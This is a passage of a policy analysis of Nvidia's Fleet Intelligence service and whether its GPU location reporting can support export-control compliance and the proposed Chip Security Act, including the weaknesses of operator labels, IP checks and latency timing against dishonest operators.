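The simplest location information is the operator's own label. An operator can name a compute zone when enrolling a machine, and can later overwrite or delete the name. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives data centers, states and countries as examples of zones, and tells users to assign machines to them on the website. Since version 1.4.2 of the service, the agent has supplied the label instead, according to Nvidia's *Inventory*, and a machine without one appears as "Unassigned". In both versions, the operator declares the zone.

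Nvidia could also look up the machine's network address. The April version of the agent includes a function that identifies a cloud provider from a public IP address, as pkg.go.dev's *machineinfo* (2026) shows. Checking the address would catch an operator who moved machines and forgot to update the label, but not one who was deliberately lying. The agent can be set to send its reports through a proxy, an intermediate server whose address Nvidia would see instead of the host's.

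The third possibility is network delay. Nvidia (2026) built the agent on gpud, an open-source monitoring program. The gpud packages listed on pkg.go.dev include one for measuring network delay, which can contact a public system of relay servers. It isn't clear whether Fleet Intelligence uses this package. If it does, the host takes the measurement and can report any figure. The attestation record in the April version has no field for delay, and the manual lists no monitoring component for delay or location.

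Nvidia could get a better measurement from the attestation process it already has. Its server issues the nonce and later receives an answer that only the GPU can sign, so the server could time the exchange and apply the physical limit of 100 km per millisecond. But the exchange would have to be fast:

100 km/ms × 200 ms = 20,000 km

An exchange that took longer than a fifth of a second wouldn't rule out any location on Earth, because no two places are much more than 20,000 km apart. Nvidia hasn't said that its servers time the exchange at all, so on the public evidence, no delay measurement in Fleet Intelligence is tied to a GPU's signature.

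There is also no sign that any part of the location check runs in GSP-RM. According to its manual, the agent needs a data center driver of version 510 or newer, and Nvidia released the first of these in January 2022, almost four years before it announced the service. GSP-RM comes with the driver, so the agent's basic functions can't depend on firmware that Nvidia wrote for the service. Newer GPUs need newer drivers, and Nvidia could have added such firmware to those, but it hasn't described doing so. The signed evidence probably doesn't originate in GSP-RM either, since Nvidia's own accounts attribute the H100's attestation report to the FSP or to SEC2.

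These conclusions could go out of date quickly. pkg.go.dev notes that the newest version of the agent no longer includes the attestation package in the form it had in April, and Nvidia has released several versions of the cloud service since then. An auditor should examine the current source, and ask Nvidia questions that source code on the host can't answer:

- Does the service take a machine's location from the operator's label, its network address, a delay measurement, or some combination?
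- If it measures delay, which computer does the timing, and must the GPU sign the answer?
- Does Nvidia compare the GPUs that report with the ones it has sold to that customer?
- Does BIS receive records from Nvidia, or from the company under audit?

The last question matters because the service lets operators download an inventory report as a CSV file, which anyone can edit. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that BIS audits use records from the tool, but doesn't say how those records reach BIS. According to the older user guide, Nvidia's servers keep data for 365 days by default, so BIS could ask Nvidia for the original data.

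### The 20-mile estimate

News reports about the November announcement included an estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Voltgrid took the figure from Tech Times, which attributed it to CSET. It probably comes from *Tracking AI Chips*, the September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen. Anyone relying on the figure should check that report for its assumptions about the servers and how quickly the GPU answers.

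As Voltgrid reports it, the estimate applies to a general method in which trusted servers time a signal's round trip to the chip. It isn't a measurement of Fleet Intelligence, and quoting it as the service's accuracy would be a mistake unless Nvidia confirms that the service uses this method.

The number is plausible for the general method. Twenty miles is about 32 km, and the physical limit converts that to a very short round trip:

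32 km ÷ 100 km/ms = 0.32 ms

The estimate is a best case because it requires a server close to the data center, a fairly direct cable, and almost no delay at the other end. Alpay and Alpay's best result was similar, at 44 km (27 miles), and their measurement didn't include waiting for a GPU to sign anything.

An accuracy of 20 miles would be enough to tell most countries apart, which is what an export rule usually requires, but not always enough near a border. Parts of Singapore, for example, are within 20 miles of Johor in Malaysia, and new BIS rules require an export license for both countries, according to Martin. At that accuracy, the method also couldn't reliably tell neighboring data centers apart, as Voltgrid notes.

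Fleet Intelligence reports how busy a GPU is but not who is using it, and more accurate location data wouldn't change that. This is a serious gap for neoclouds in particular, because they rent GPUs to people elsewhere. A GPU could stay in its approved building while a customer in a prohibited country used it over the internet. The new BIS rules are meant to prevent this, and Nvidia says it is applying them worldwide, but a neocloud would have to enforce them by checking its customers' identities.

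### Cooperative and dishonest operators

Fleet Intelligence is useful to an operator that wants to follow the rules, even if its location data is only a label. A company with thousands of machines in several countries can lose track of some of them. A central inventory that updates itself would show when a machine stopped reporting or appeared on an unexpected network. On Blackwell and later GPUs, the signed evidence would also show whether someone had swapped a GPU, or whether a GPU was running firmware that Nvidia doesn't recognize. The company could give BIS a more current and detailed record than an annual count of serial numbers.

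The service may also help honest tenants check on an operator. Nvidia offers it to cloud tenants, and a tenant who rents a whole machine controls the agent on it. If the GPU is a Blackwell model in normal mode, the tenant could obtain its signed identity, and Nvidia could compare that with its sales records. The comparison might show that a GPU sold to a company in one country is being rented out by another company elsewhere. Because the tenant's traffic would still cross the operator's network, the comparison could more easily expose a suspicious sale than establish the GPU's location.

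The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is good evidence that this kind of reporting works at scale when operators cooperate. But until the November announcement, customers chose whether to install the agent, and an operator planning to smuggle GPUs would have had little reason to install it. The figure is therefore almost no evidence of how well the service resists such an operator.

The signed evidence still has some value against a dishonest operator. The operator couldn't invent a Blackwell GPU, pass off one GPU's evidence as another's, or, if Nvidia checks the nonce, replay yesterday's evidence. To keep a smuggled GPU in good standing, the operator would have to let it sign new evidence every day under its own identity. That would give Nvidia a continuing record that the GPU exists and works, which could help investigators who later found it in the wrong place.

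But nothing that Nvidia is known to include in the evidence depends on the GPU's location, so an operator could supply genuine evidence with a false location label. Tech Times, as quoted by Voltgrid, also reports that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. Stanciuc's article says the requirement makes cloud companies "prove where each rented GPU sits", which is more than the published design supports. The companies will only state where each GPU is, and they will prove which chip answered for Blackwell GPUs but only state it for Hopper GPUs.

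An operator who mislabels a machine still leaves a dated record on Nvidia's servers, which an inspector could compare with what is in the building. Nvidia says it will continue to verify shipments at customers' sites, so it evidently doesn't plan to rely on the software alone. The service could help inspectors decide which sites to visit, and their visits could catch false labels that the service can't detect.

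The requirement also covers only some of the companies that might divert GPUs. A smuggler could buy through a business that isn't a neocloud, or buy second-hand. A neocloud could also enroll most of its GPUs and leave out the ones it had moved, unless Nvidia checks enrollments against sales.

### The Chip Security Act and the dispute over feasibility

The November requirement is Nvidia's own policy, whereas the Chip Security Act would require location verification by law. Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025 and were still considering it on 30 November 2026, according to Voltgrid.

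The draft would accept methods that require little from the GPU. In Newsroom America's summary, "company attestations" appear to be statements by a company, not reports signed by a GPU, and the location signals are based on network pings. On this reading, the bill wouldn't require Nvidia to add anything to GSP-RM or change its hardware. Fleet Intelligence might already satisfy the bill, either because the operator's label counts as a company's statement or because host software could answer the pings. A regulator who wanted more would have to require it in the detailed rules, for instance by making the GPU sign the reply whose delay the server measures.

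People who disagree about whether the bill is feasible may have different requirements in mind. When lawmakers introduced it, they said the necessary technology already existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected in March 2026 that the tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Foster gave a contrary account of what Nvidia had told him privately in an interview with MIT Technology Review that November.

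Foster's account deserves some weight because he is describing technical discussions with the company that would have to do the work. But he supports the bill, he said Nvidia never put anything in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. He also said he hadn't asked why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily. In this account, he doesn't say how well the measures would have to work against an operator trying to defeat them.

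Fleet Intelligence has largely settled the question of feasibility in Foster's favor, if feasible means that a willing operator can report where its GPUs are. "Untested" was already a doubtful description in March, three months after Nvidia announced the service, and it is harder to defend now that the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The association's doubts are more reasonable if feasible means that a GPU's location report must be reliable even when its operator is lying. Nvidia has not shown that it can do this, and the service it is about to require doesn't appear to be designed for it. Blackwell GPUs can already sign a fresh number from Nvidia's server, which is part of what such a check needs. The check also needs a fast enough answer and trusted servers close enough to time it, and both are still missing.

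Foster told the magazine that in the new year he intends to introduce a stricter bill that would go beyond location reports and require licenses to operate advanced GPUs. If the GPU itself had to enforce those licenses, Fleet Intelligence couldn't provide that enforcement, because it is a read-only program on the host. It can't stop a GPU from running, and an operator could remove it.
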